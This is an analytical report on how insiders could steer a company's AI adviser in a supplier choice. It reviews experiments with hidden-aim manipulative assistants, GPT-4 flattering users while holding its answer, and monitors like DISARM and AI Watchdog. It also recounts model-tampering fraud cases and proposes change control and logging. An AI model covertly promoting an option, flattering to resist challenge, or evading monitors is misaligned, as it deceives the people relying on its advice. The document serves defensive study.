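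Other evidence points to no difference. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. People presumably trust experts too, so it may be hard for an AI label to make a message more persuasive than an expert label does. None of these studies compared an AI adviser with a colleague known to favour North, which would be a fairer test for the supplier case.

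### Hidden aims in short conversations

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a steered adviser in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. One version of the assistant was designed to help. The other two had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one of these was also given a set of manipulation techniques from psychology.

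In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the assistant that had only a hidden aim, compared with 28.3% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) They switched to the best option in 5.3% of cases with the first assistant and 31.7% with the second. The gap in harmful switches was similar in the emotional scenarios, at 42.3% compared with 12.8%.

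The psychological techniques made almost no difference to how often people switched. This suggests the manager at the pump manufacturer wouldn't need any skill in manipulation. She would only need to give the adviser an aim, and it would produce the arguments.

Most people also found the slanted assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% said the assistant with only a hidden aim was helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. When the assistant also used psychological techniques, 28.9% mentioned such signs, so the techniques may have made it easier to catch without making it more effective.

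The purchases were imaginary, and people decided alone with no money or reputation at stake, so they might check more carefully before signing a real contract. Even with the helpful assistant, more than a quarter of the purchase cases ended up worse than before, which suggests that many people didn't hold their first choice very firmly.

Professionals who do check the advice may face a different problem. "GenAI as a Power Persuader", a study described in Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, followed 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when the consultants questioned an answer.

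GPT-4 usually defended its original conclusion, at first by adding statistics that supported it. When a consultant pushed further, it apologized and flattered but kept the conclusion, and then used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. Walsh's account doesn't give the number of consultants who changed their recommendations, so it is better evidence of the model's behaviour than of its effect. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

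Nobody had steered GPT-4 in that study. But if a committee member challenges a steered adviser in the chat and it gives her three more reasons for North, she may end up more convinced than before and feel that she has done her duty by asking. The study recommends checking facts outside the chat, which seems right, but this won't reveal an omission if every fact the adviser gave her is true.

### One point or twenty-one

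The largest field experiment on hidden persuasion found that it had very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

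Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. At first glance, the small effect of covert argument seems reassuring for the committee, because steering is also covert.

I doubt that secrecy explains most of the gap. The quiet chatbot could steer users only when its subject came up, and few people ask a chatbot about economic policy in their spare time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla similarly conclude that chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations, so survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies. The supplier committee lacks this protection because it deliberately consults the adviser about North and South shortly before it votes.

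How hard the AI argues also matters. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models explicitly told to argue for a side had a large effect on people's answers, while models that gave information in their usual way had no detectable effect. A recommendation built around North's strengths may therefore influence a decision a good deal more than a faint lean in the adviser's background remarks, which may have no effect.

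People also start with firmer views on politics than on castings. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that participants were unsure about, and an AI with a hidden aim moved participants' beliefs by 15 points on a 100-point scale in a single conversation. A committee member who has never visited either foundry is probably more like those participants than like a voter with settled opinions about the economy.

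Timing also favours the manager. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate persuasive effect remained a month later. That decay matters a lot in an election campaign but hardly at all in a committee meeting later the same day, because a contract the committee approves stays in force even after its members lose enthusiasm.

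However, the committee may only read a memo. In the same experiments, a conversation persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a fixed message by the same model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers largely because it could produce more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI that was limited to human speed and length. A two-page memo removes much of that advantage, so I expect it to persuade less than a long chat.

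There is little evidence of mass persuasion by AI outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) contrasts the striking results of studies with the lack of visible effects in the world, and concludes that the ability to persuade shown in experiments hasn't carried over. This is a fair reason to distrust large effects found in short online tasks. It is weaker evidence about companies, because a steered procurement decision wouldn't show up in an opinion poll. A manager steering the adviser also needs to sway only three or four people, and a small push is enough if they are already close to undecided.

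### Telling people about the slant

If the problem is that the committee doesn't know about the interest, the obvious remedy is to disclose it. Smith and colleagues tested a thorough form of disclosure with 488 people who sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about savings towards risky investments. Of these people, 238 used an interface called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, the interface showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking a tag highlighted the phrase, explained the tactic and named the hidden incentive it might serve.

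People who received these disclosures moved 3.3 points towards the AI's objective, 78% less than the 15.3 points among people who did not. They also trusted the AI's intentions much less and rated its advice as more biased, but their intention to act on the advice fell less.

Before each reply, the AI planned which tactic and incentive to use, and the DISARM interface displayed the plan. A real company would have to work this out from the text. When Smith and colleagues tried that, two of the researchers agreed only moderately on which tactics appeared in 100 replies, and a language model hardly agreed with either of them. The 78% therefore shows what accurate disclosure can do, but the pump manufacturer doesn't have accurate disclosure, because the manager won't reveal her plan.

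Warnings during a conversation can reduce how often people follow slanted advice. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that monitors a conversation and raises an alert when it detects flattery, favouritism towards a brand or one of three other manipulative patterns. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation. People followed 71.7% of the slanted recommendations without warnings and 53.7% when warned at the moment of detection. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each warning made a significant difference.

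Four-fifths of the participants in that experiment flagged none of the slanted replies, and the warnings that changed what people did had no clear effect on how much they flagged. Replies that used flattery or excessive agreement had the lowest flagging rate, at 4%, and the highest compliance rate, at 77%. Asking committee members whether the adviser seemed biased is therefore a poor test of whether it influenced them. Even recognizing the slant may not protect them, since Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the effect of the promotion.

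*Just the Facts* (2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with my inference about hidden interests. In that experiment, an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, and some of them were warned that it would try to persuade them. Belief still fell by 9.1 points among those who were warned. If knowing an adviser's aim makes people sceptical, the warning should have weakened the effect, but it didn't detectably do so.

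The likely explanation is that the AI had good evidence, which a warning doesn't weaken. DISARM, by contrast, identified particular phrases and explained what was wrong with them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. Steering with true documents has elements of both, because the committee can inspect every reason it receives but is deceived by how those reasons were selected.

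For this kind of steering, a general warning that the adviser "may be biased" would probably achieve little. A specific one might do better: "Procurement wrote 26 of the 30 documents behind this answer, and set the weight on punctuality." An organization could write this notice from records of who wrote what, without having to detect manipulation. The committee would learn from it who chose the evidence, which Milgrom's buyer knows from the start. No experiment described here tested such a notice, and people would soon stop reading it if it appeared under every answer.

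### Five votes

A committee can correct individual mistakes, but only if its members make different ones. The manufacturer's committee has four members and could tie, so suppose it adds a fifth. Each member, working alone, picks the better supplier with probability p. The chance that at least three of the five are right is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each member of a five-person committee is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five consult the same adviser, which somebody has steered to the wrong answer, each member might defer to it with probability 40% and otherwise use their own judgment. Each member is then right 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and the majority is right 35% of the time.

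Deference does damage well below 40%. If members defer 10% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time, and at 20% it is right 61% of the time. At about 29%, the committee does no better than a coin toss. Beyond that point, adding members makes the majority less accurate, because each member is usually wrong and a larger group reflects that tendency more reliably. With nine members and 40% deference, the majority is right 31% of the time, compared with 90% if nobody defers.

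An honest adviser can also fail to improve a group's decisions. If it is right 80% of the time and members defer to it 40% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, the same as with no adviser. The adviser is more accurate than any single member, but its errors push all the members toward the same wrong answer.

The calculation assumes that members judge independently apart from the adviser's influence. Real colleagues read the same files and went to the same trade fair, so the starting figure of 84% is probably too high. Members may also defer as a group. If there is a 40% chance that the whole committee defers and a 60% chance that nobody does, the majority is right 50% of the time, rather than 35%. Members also talk before they vote. Someone who has visited South's foundry could persuade the others, or someone who quotes the adviser confidently could win over people who had ignored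 it.

The 40% is an assumption, and there is little evidence from real boards or management teams to replace it. None of the experiments above involved such a group making a decision whose consequences it would face. The participants were mostly members of the public deciding alone, and the consultants, though real professionals, were working on a made-up company. Krafton's dispute and the cancelled humanities grants involved real decisions, but nobody can rerun them without ChatGPT to see what would have changed. Directors know more about their business than an online participant knows about an invented product, and they can lose their jobs. But they are also short of time, and many receive the advice in a summary that somebody else wrote. It isn't clear whether 40% is too high or too low for them.

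The table compares some remedies under the same assumptions. In the rows with a second adviser, members defer 40% of the time if the two advisers agree and rely on their own judgment if the advisers disagree.

| Arrangement | Chance that the majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| No adviser | 84% |
| One steered adviser | 35% |
| One steered adviser, but two members judge independently | 56% |
| One steered adviser, but three members judge independently | 67% |
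| A second adviser that is independent and right 80% of the time | 74% |
| A second adviser that repeats the steered answer 90% of the time | 40% |

A good second adviser helps here mainly by disagreeing with the first, which sends the members back to their own judgment. It can only disagree if it differs from the first in the part that somebody steered. A different vendor's model that searches the same supplier files will also retrieve the manager's ten passages. More generally, Hill points out that adding contributors doesn't necessarily add independence, because different systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing. The researchers in Walsh's article recommend "judge agents", AI systems that criticize another system's answers, but these can have the same problem. A judge agent that sees only the answer and the documents behind it may confirm that North is punctual, with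 no way to detect what is missing.

A second adviser that agrees with the first could even do harm. The figures in the table are for members who defer no more often to two advisers than to one, but people usually find two matching opinions more convincing than one. If agreement between a steered adviser and its near-copy raised deference from 40% to 60%, the majority would be right in only 14% of the cases where the two agreed.

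Two or three members could read the bids and write down their preferences before seeing the adviser's answer, which would cost less than a second system. According to research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, making people commit to a judgment first has reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three measures of this kind failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

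The table also assumes that these members stick to what they wrote and are still right 70% of the time without the adviser. They would need to get the bids from the suppliers or the finance department, because if the procurement manager prepares their reading, they will form their opinions from her selection of the evidence.

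## Fraud and misconduct cases in which insiders altered a trusted model

The best-documented cases of insiders changing a model that other people trusted involve financial models and an official index, not language models. One model forecast share prices, another valued complicated contracts, a third estimated how much a bank could lose, and the index ranked countries. None of these systems can produce arguments or memos for a committee, as an AI adviser can. They are still comparable because people relied on output that an insider could quietly change, and trusted it partly because it seemed to come from a system rather than from a colleague with something to gain.

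The comparison is weaker on detection. A fund that values a contract at $10 million will find out whether that is right when it sells. The pump manufacturer will never learn how South's castings would have performed if the committee chooses North, so a steered recommendation may go unnoticed for longer than a false price.

### Fourteen models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma Investments, a New York firm that manages more than $60 billion, trades on the forecasts of many models. It reviewed each model before using it. But a model's behaviour also depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that Two Sigma kept in a database. Someone who changed those numbers could alter an approved model without touching the rest of it.

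In a January 2025 order against Two Sigma, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that employees had flagged in March 2019 that many of their colleagues could write to this database freely. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) recounts the SEC's finding that the firm then waited four years to deal with the problem.

In November 2021, two years and eight months after the warning, a researcher began changing the parameters of models already in use. He had altered fourteen models by August 2023. Two Sigma had a ticket system for requesting changes, but according to the order, the firm carried out the requests without review. Forms and records can make such a system look like a control even when nobody has to approve the changes.

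Some of Two Sigma's funds gained more than $400 million from the changes, while others lost about $165 million. The clients who lost money were not the ones who benefited. Because the gains were more than twice the losses, a supervisor who watched only the firm's total profits would have had no reason to worry. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties.

According to the order, Two Sigma discovered the changes by monitoring the database, which it began doing only in 2023. Stempel, reporting for Reuters on the later charges against the researcher, writes that authorities said employees noticed some models' forecasts were more alike than they should have been. These may be two stages of one discovery, since odd forecasts can show that something is wrong and a record of changes can show who did it. In either case, the firm found the changes fairly soon after it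 started looking.

Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested them. But the firm had good lawyers and presumably would have fought a finding it could easily disprove.

### The charges against Jian Wu

The claims about the researcher himself, former Two Sigma senior vice president Jian Wu, are still allegations. In September 2025 the SEC sued him, and prosecutors announced an indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors called Wu a fugitive at the time, and news outlets don't seem to have reported an arrest, plea or trial since.

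Two Sigma required each new model to add forecasts that its existing models didn't already make. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu, a model developer, presented his models as unique after making undisclosed changes that caused them to effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release.

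Copying a good forecast may sound harmless. But suppose a firm averages the forecasts of five models, whose errors are independent and equally large. Each model then has a weight of 20%, and the average has a typical error of 1/√5, or about 0.45 times that of a single model. If the fifth model secretly copies the first, the first model's view gets 40% of the weight, and the typical error becomes:

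√(2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 5 = √7 / 5 ≈ 0.53

With only the four genuine models, the error would be 1/√4, or 0.50. The firm would therefore do better with no fifth model than with the copy, even though the copy's forecasts are as accurate as the other models'. Two Sigma's real method of combining forecasts is surely more complicated, but the SEC describes a similar result, in which the firm bought and sold securities in amounts and concentrations it hadn't intended. A committee makes the same mistake if it consults a second AI adviser built on the same slanted files and counts their answers as two separate opinions.

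Wu's pay rose from $2.8 million in 2021 to about $23 million in 2022. Prosecutors allege that when Two Sigma began to investigate, he made more unauthorized changes to hide the earlier ones. The firm cancelled $8 million of his performance grants but, according to the SEC, has not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses.

If the allegations are true, Wu wanted the firm to conclude that his models deserved a large bonus. He had no interest in which shares it bought, and the misdirected trades were a side effect. An insider can likewise damage a company's AI adviser for reasons unrelated to its advice. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on how often colleagues accept the adviser's recommendations could make it more agreeable. It would then recommend North to the procurement manager because she already preferred it.

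In a December 2023 court petition, before anyone had charged him, Wu blamed the losses on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He had a motive to say this, because he was preparing to sue colleagues for defamation. The SEC's order supports him on the weak controls. Weak controls don't necessarily mean that the firm had accepted his changes, but when many people can alter a model freely, it is harder to show that any one of them knew he was doing something wrong.

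### Infinity Q's independent prices

Infinity Q, a much smaller investment firm in New York, used an outside company's model to value many of its holdings. James Velissaris, its founder and chief investment officer, ran a mutual fund and a hedge fund with about $3 billion in claimed assets between them. Much of that was in swaps, privately negotiated contracts that had no market price. Infinity Q reassured investors by telling them that Bloomberg's valuation service priced the swaps independently.

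Customers couldn't rewrite the service's standard models for common contracts. For unusual contracts, its engineers sometimes built a custom model whose code the customer could edit. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Scott Lindell, Infinity Q's chief risk and compliance officer, a user could see this code only by clicking on a small box. A note at the bottom warned customers to check that their entries matched the contract. Velissaris saved the custom models and reused them for new positions.

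The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Velissaris lists four methods: editing the code, entering terms he knew were wrong, choosing models that couldn't properly value the contract, and picking whichever market data gave him a convenient price. Only the first required access to the model's workings, so locking the code would not have prevented the other three. Those correspond roughly to slanting the files an AI adviser reads, choosing an unsuitable adviser, and selecting the answer one likes.

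In the first three months of 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, the mutual fund reported a gain of 8.95% while its benchmark, an index of hedge funds, lost 8.98%. The SEC alleges that Velissaris had stepped up the manipulation because the funds were close to failing. The reported results brought in hundreds of millions of dollars from investors. By September the funds were overvalued by more than $1 billion, and since 2019 he had collected about $26.9 million in fees he wasn't entitled to.

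#### Two prices for one contract

Some of the false values were visibly wrong. Infinity Q sometimes valued identical contracts at very different prices in its mutual fund and its hedge fund, although it had promised in its documents to use one price for both. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of Infinity Q Sentenced* also describes prices that could be right only if volatility, the size of price movements, were negative, which is impossible.

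A simplified example shows how anyone could spot such a price without seeing the model. In a variance swap, one side pays the other based on how far the variance of a price (its volatility squared) ends up from an agreed level. Suppose a fund has sold such a swap at a level of 400 and earns $1,000 for each point the variance ends up below that level. Variance can't go below zero, so the fund can earn at most $400,000. A reported value of $450,000 would require a variance of −50.

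Recommendations have no such limits, so arithmetic can't show that "North is the better supplier" is wrong. The conflicting prices are a more useful parallel, because a company can also ask its adviser to assess two suppliers with identical records and check whether the answers agree.

#### Assurances

Infinity Q had a three-person valuation committee, but according to the SEC, it had stopped holding formal meetings by the end of 2018, and Velissaris alone decided what the contracts were worth. Lindell, a committee member, received several warnings. In December 2019 he compared the firm's values with those of a bank on the other side of the contracts, found substantial differences, and emailed Velissaris, "Please have a look." In July 2020 a contract paid $430,000 less than its valuation the day before. Around the same time, Lindell learned of allegations that the fund had reported mathematically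 impossible values. The SEC alleges that Lindell raised each matter with Velissaris, accepted his assurances and did nothing more.

Lindell meanwhile told investors that the pricing service was independent, and in 2018 he told representatives of the mutual fund's board that Infinity Q didn't price any securities itself. The SEC accused him mainly of negligence and later announced a final judgment against him in its notice *Scott Lindell*. According to the complaint, he knew that Velissaris could override the service's prices. People can evidently keep calling a system independent when they know an insider controls it, perhaps because the outside company's name is on the output.

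The auditor did better than Lindell in principle, because it chose contracts and valued them itself. But it got the terms of those contracts from Velissaris, who had forged them to match his false prices, so it concluded that the prices were reasonable even though its method may have been sound. The pump manufacturer would have the same problem if it hired a consultant to check the adviser's recommendation but let the procurement manager provide the supplier files.

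The SEC opened its inquiry in May 2020, and the overvaluation passed $1 billion four months later. Velissaris altered documents before handing them over and invented minutes for committee meetings. Infinity Q removed him in February 2021, and the funds sold their contracts for hundreds of millions of dollars less than he had said they were worth. He pleaded guilty, and the judge refused to let him withdraw the plea and sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Godoy, 2023, *Infinity Q founder sentenced to 15 years for lying about asset values*).

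### JPMorgan's halved risk

The JPMorgan Chase case differs because the change to the model was official. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the largest positions the "London Whale". Most of the detail comes from the bank's own *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

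Like other banks, JPMorgan limited its traders by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on 95 trading days out of 100. In January 2012, its Chief Investment Office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The office could have sold some of its positions, but it was also developing a new VaR model, which the bank's model reviewers approved at the end of the month. The office's VaR for January 27 was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one, for the same positions.

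The developer of the new model worked for the office whose risk the model measured. He had never built a VaR model before, and the bank's task force found that he had asked for more help but had not received it. The office pressed for quick approval. The reviewers knew about some weaknesses but approved the model on the understanding that the office would fix them later. Staff ran the model on spreadsheets, copying data from one to another by hand.

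One of the spreadsheets contained an error in a formula. To measure how much a rate had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum:

intended: (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average of the two rates gives 9.5%, while dividing it by their sum gives 4.8%. The sum is always twice the average, so the error halved every rate change it affected. The task force thought this had probably lowered the VaR but couldn't say by how much.

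Nobody has shown that anyone planted the error, and it looks like an honest mistake. The pressure probably affected how long it went unnoticed. If the new model had doubled the office's VaR, somebody there would surely have checked the spreadsheets that same day. Instead it produced the figure everybody wanted, and the error survived until May. An AI adviser's innocent faults are likely to be filtered in the same way if the procurement manager reports them, because she'll complain about the ones that favour South and leave the others alone.

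It is doubtful whether this was steering, since senior managers knew that a new model was coming and that it would reduce the figure. Investors did not know about the model, which the bank did not mention in April when it reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office. By then the press was writing about the trades and losses were growing. On May 10 the bank went back to the old model and corrected the average to $129 million.

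The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012, so the office might have explained away warnings from an accurate VaR model too.

### Seven places for China

The people who changed the data behind the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking were authorized to edit it, and most seem not to have wanted the result. The ranking compared about 190 economies each year by how easy their regulations were for companies. Governments cared a good deal about their rank, and some changed laws to improve it. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale gave the Bank's board its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

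Shortly before the 2018 edition came out in October 2017, the team's figures showed China falling from 78th place to 85th. The Bank's leaders were then trying to persuade member governments, including China's, to agree to a capital increase. WilmerHale found that senior staff in the office of the president, Jim Yong Kim, pressured the team, as did the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers. Staff first considered changing the method, for example by counting Hong Kong's results towards China's. The team eventually reviewed China's answers on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and found some it could change. The changes raised China's score by nearly a point and kept it in 78th place.

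Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her. The Fund's board reviewed them in October 2021 and decided that they did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. The dispute is over who requested which changes. The Bank had already concluded in its own review that the published data were wrong and that China should have ranked 85th.

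In the 2020 edition, changes to the data put Saudi Arabia ahead of Jordan as the most improved country. The pressure could also lower a country's rank, as it did for Azerbaijan, which appeared in 34th place instead of 28th.

A country's rank in *Doing Business* depended on dozens of judgments about what a law meant in practice, and many could reasonably go either way. Insiders could help China without inventing a statistic, by reopening only the judgments that had gone against it and stopping when the rank was high enough. The procurement manager can do much the same with a scoring sheet for castings. Scores in the middle of the ranking were also so close together that one point made a difference of seven places, much as a small shift in weights decides between North and South.

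WilmerHale also described a team that feared retaliation. Several members knew the changes were improper, but nobody reported them through the Bank's internal channels until June 2020, more than two and a half years after the 2018 edition appeared. The Bank suspended the ranking that August and abolished it a year later.

### The four cases side by side

The entries for Two Sigma combine the settled findings with the untested charges against Wu, and the motive comes only from the charges.

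| | Two Sigma | Infinity Q | JPMorgan | *Doing Business* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could make changes | Many employees, through an open database and a ticket system | The founder, in an outside company's service | A developer in the trading office, with the reviewers' approval | The team that compiled the index |
| Motive | A larger bonus (alleged) | Fees, and keeping the funds alive | Getting under a risk limit without selling | Satisfying superiors, who wanted to avoid offending China and later to favour Saudi Arabia |
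| Control that existed | Review of models before release | Valuation committee and outside auditor | Separate model reviewers | Published method and internal review of data |
| Why it failed | Nobody reviewed changes after release | The committee stopped meeting, and the auditor received forged contract terms | The reviewers approved a hurried model with known weaknesses | The pressure came from people senior to the team |
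| How long it lasted | 21 months | 4 years | About 3 months | Two editions, with 32 months from the first to an internal report |
| What exposed it | Monitoring of the database, and forecasts that were too similar | Conflicting and impossible prices, and an SEC inquiry | Large trading losses | Reports by staff |

### Warnings that changed nothing

In every case, someone inside the organization knew about the weakness, or about the change itself, well before it became public. Two Sigma's employees had reported the open database, Lindell had compared the prices, JPMorgan's reviewers had listed faults in the new model, and the *Doing Business* team had altered the figures itself. Better detection alone would therefore not have been enough. The people who noticed also needed to be able to tell someone who could act and had no stake in the result. Only Two Sigma's employees seem to have had anyone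 like that, and their firm still took four years to address the problem.

Tighter access controls would probably have stopped the changes at Two Sigma and made them harder at Infinity Q. At JPMorgan and the World Bank, the people who made the changes were supposed to have access to the model, and the pressure came from colleagues who didn't need access themselves. If the pump manufacturer locks its adviser's system prompt, the procurement manager can't edit it at night. Her director can still ask the prompt's owner to add a line about punctuality, and the change will be logged as authorized.

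Comparing results exposed the altered models better than asking for explanations did. Two Sigma's staff compared models with one another, and at Infinity Q the same contract had two prices. Lindell also made a good comparison, but he took it to Velissaris, who was certain to have an explanation. An employee who finds something odd in an AI adviser's recommendation should take it to someone other than the person who maintains the adviser.

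Infinity Q is the only one of the four cases in which an insider gave false documents to an independent checker, so it isn't evidence of how common this is. It shows that a competent check can fail this way, and no improvement to the auditor's valuation method would have helped.

### The cases nobody found

These four cases are a small sample, and they include only alterations that were discovered. Suppose insiders carry out 100 crude alterations and 100 subtle ones, and organizations catch half of the crude ones and a twentieth of the subtle ones. The known cases will then be 50 crude and 5 subtle. Someone who studied them would conclude that 91% of alterations are crude, when the true figure is 50%, and would design controls for crude alterations instead of the subtle ones that mostly go undetected.

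These four cases may well be unrepresentative because they were easier to detect than most. JPMorgan's losses were too large to hide, Velissaris was careless enough to report impossible prices, and colleagues at Two Sigma could see that the altered models' forecasts were too similar. The changes to *Doing Business* involved a whole team, and some of its members eventually reported them. The figures for how long the alterations lasted are biased too, because an alteration that nobody has found is still running and has no end date to count. The cases also cannot show how often a control worked, since an insider who gave up when a reviewer asked a question would have left no court file.

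Steering a supplier decision would resemble the cases in the subtle group. The pump manufacturer might overpay for castings by a few per cent and get punctual deliveries in return, and no regulator would ask for the minutes. Courts and regulators have published no clear example of an insider steering an AI adviser in such a decision, but the lack of examples doesn't show whether it is rare or common.

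## Controlling and recording changes to the adviser

Most ways of steering a supplier decision require someone to change the AI adviser first, and a company can watch for such changes even if the decision itself looks ordinary. Change control means rules on who may alter a system, who must approve each change and how the company records it. Banks and software firms have used it for decades. The main difficulty with an AI adviser is that the people who know enough to maintain the supplier files usually care which supplier wins.

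### Prompts, documents and training files

The system prompt is the easiest part to control because it is short. Version-control software records every version and who changed it, and a second person has to approve each new version before it goes live. At the pump manufacturer, an approver from finance would see the old and new wording side by side and notice that the weight on price had fallen from 65% to 55%. The manager may have a good reason for the change, but she would have to explain it to a colleague in writing, which should deter someone who expected no questions. The adviser must also run only approved prompts, or an insider can bypass the review, as someone did at xAI.

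Requiring approval for changes to the adviser costs little money but causes delay. If approval takes a day, a wrong phone number in the prompt stays wrong for a day. Companies therefore add a faster route for emergencies, and people soon use it for many changes that aren't urgent. Approval can also become a formality when two administrators mostly review each other's minor edits, such as spelling corrections. Staff at Two Sigma carried out change tickets without reviewing them.

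A company can test whether its approvers still read what they approve by planting improper changes in the queue and blocking them from going live. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar test for the filters that screen training data. An approver who passes ten planted changes out of ten probably isn't reading them. Someone who caught even a quarter of such changes would miss all ten only about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056).

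Each document in the corpus needs an owner, an author and a date. People who remove a document should have to archive it instead of deleting it, because deletions can slant the corpus more than additions do. Recording authors also lets the software count how many of the retrieved passages came from one department. These measures would not stop the manager from adding her ten true passages, which would properly carry her own name.

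Labelling 5,000 old files at three minutes each takes 250 hours, more than six weeks of one person's time. A few years later, the listed owner of half the files may be a department, such as "Procurement", or someone who has left, and someone may have renewed all the review dates in one afternoon without reviewing the files.

Training files are usually protected with a digital signature. Software reduces the file to a short string called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and the approver signs the hash with a secret key. Before training starts, the training software recalculates the hash and stops if it doesn't match the signed one. This prevents an insider from swapping examples after approval. It doesn't catch examples that already favoured North when the approver signed, so somebody still has to read the examples about suppliers.

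Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar check on the finished model, comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the approved copy. A company that runs its own model can do this, but one that rents a vendor's model usually can't see the weights and has to trust a version name. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many such measures slow people down and think this keeps the industry from adopting them. An engineer can also store the approver's key on the training server so that jobs can run overnight, but then a signature no longer shows that the approver authorized the job.

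### Who should maintain the adviser

Separation of duties means, at a minimum, that nobody approves their own changes. A stricter version keeps people with a stake in the adviser's answers from maintaining it at all. But procurement may know that North's late delivery in August was the manufacturer's own fault when the IT department doesn't, and if procurement can't edit the files, the adviser will make more unintentional mistakes. A reasonable compromise is for procurement to propose changes and for somebody with no interest in castings to decide on them.

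That person needs expertise and standing as well as independence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, recommends "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. An IT administrator who reviews a supplier weighting may be independent but probably lacks the expertise and the standing. A finance director may have all three. The guidance also treats the rigour of a review as more important than organizational structure. JPMorgan's experience supports this, because its separate model reviewers approved the hurried risk model.

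Small companies have a harder time because a firm of forty people may have only one employee who understands the adviser. Such a firm could ask its outside accountant or a non-executive director to approve only the few lines that affect purchasing and hiring.

Separation tends to weaken when people cover for a colleague on holiday or change jobs, and then keep editing rights they no longer need. Counting the people who hold those rights can reveal this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers tell regulators roughly how many people hold each level of access to their internal models. If the number of people who can edit the pump manufacturer's prompt rises from 3 to 19 in a year, its owners can tell that something has gone wrong without reading any logs.

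### Logs that can reconstruct an answer

Approval records show what somebody changed. To find out whether the change affected a decision, an investigator has to connect it to a particular answer, so the log must store the exact version of everything used to produce that answer.

| Log entry | What it could reveal in the supplier case |
| --- | --- |
| Full question, time and person asking | The manager asked only about South's risks |
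| Version of the system prompt | Price counted for 55% that day |
| Memory notes in use | A colleague's saved note set the priorities |
| Retrieved passages, with document versions and authors | The manager wrote four of the five |
| Model version and settings | The company had fine-tuned the model since the last contract |
| Every answer, including discarded ones | The memo reports one answer out of ten |
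| Final memo | The manager cut the paragraph on North's finances |

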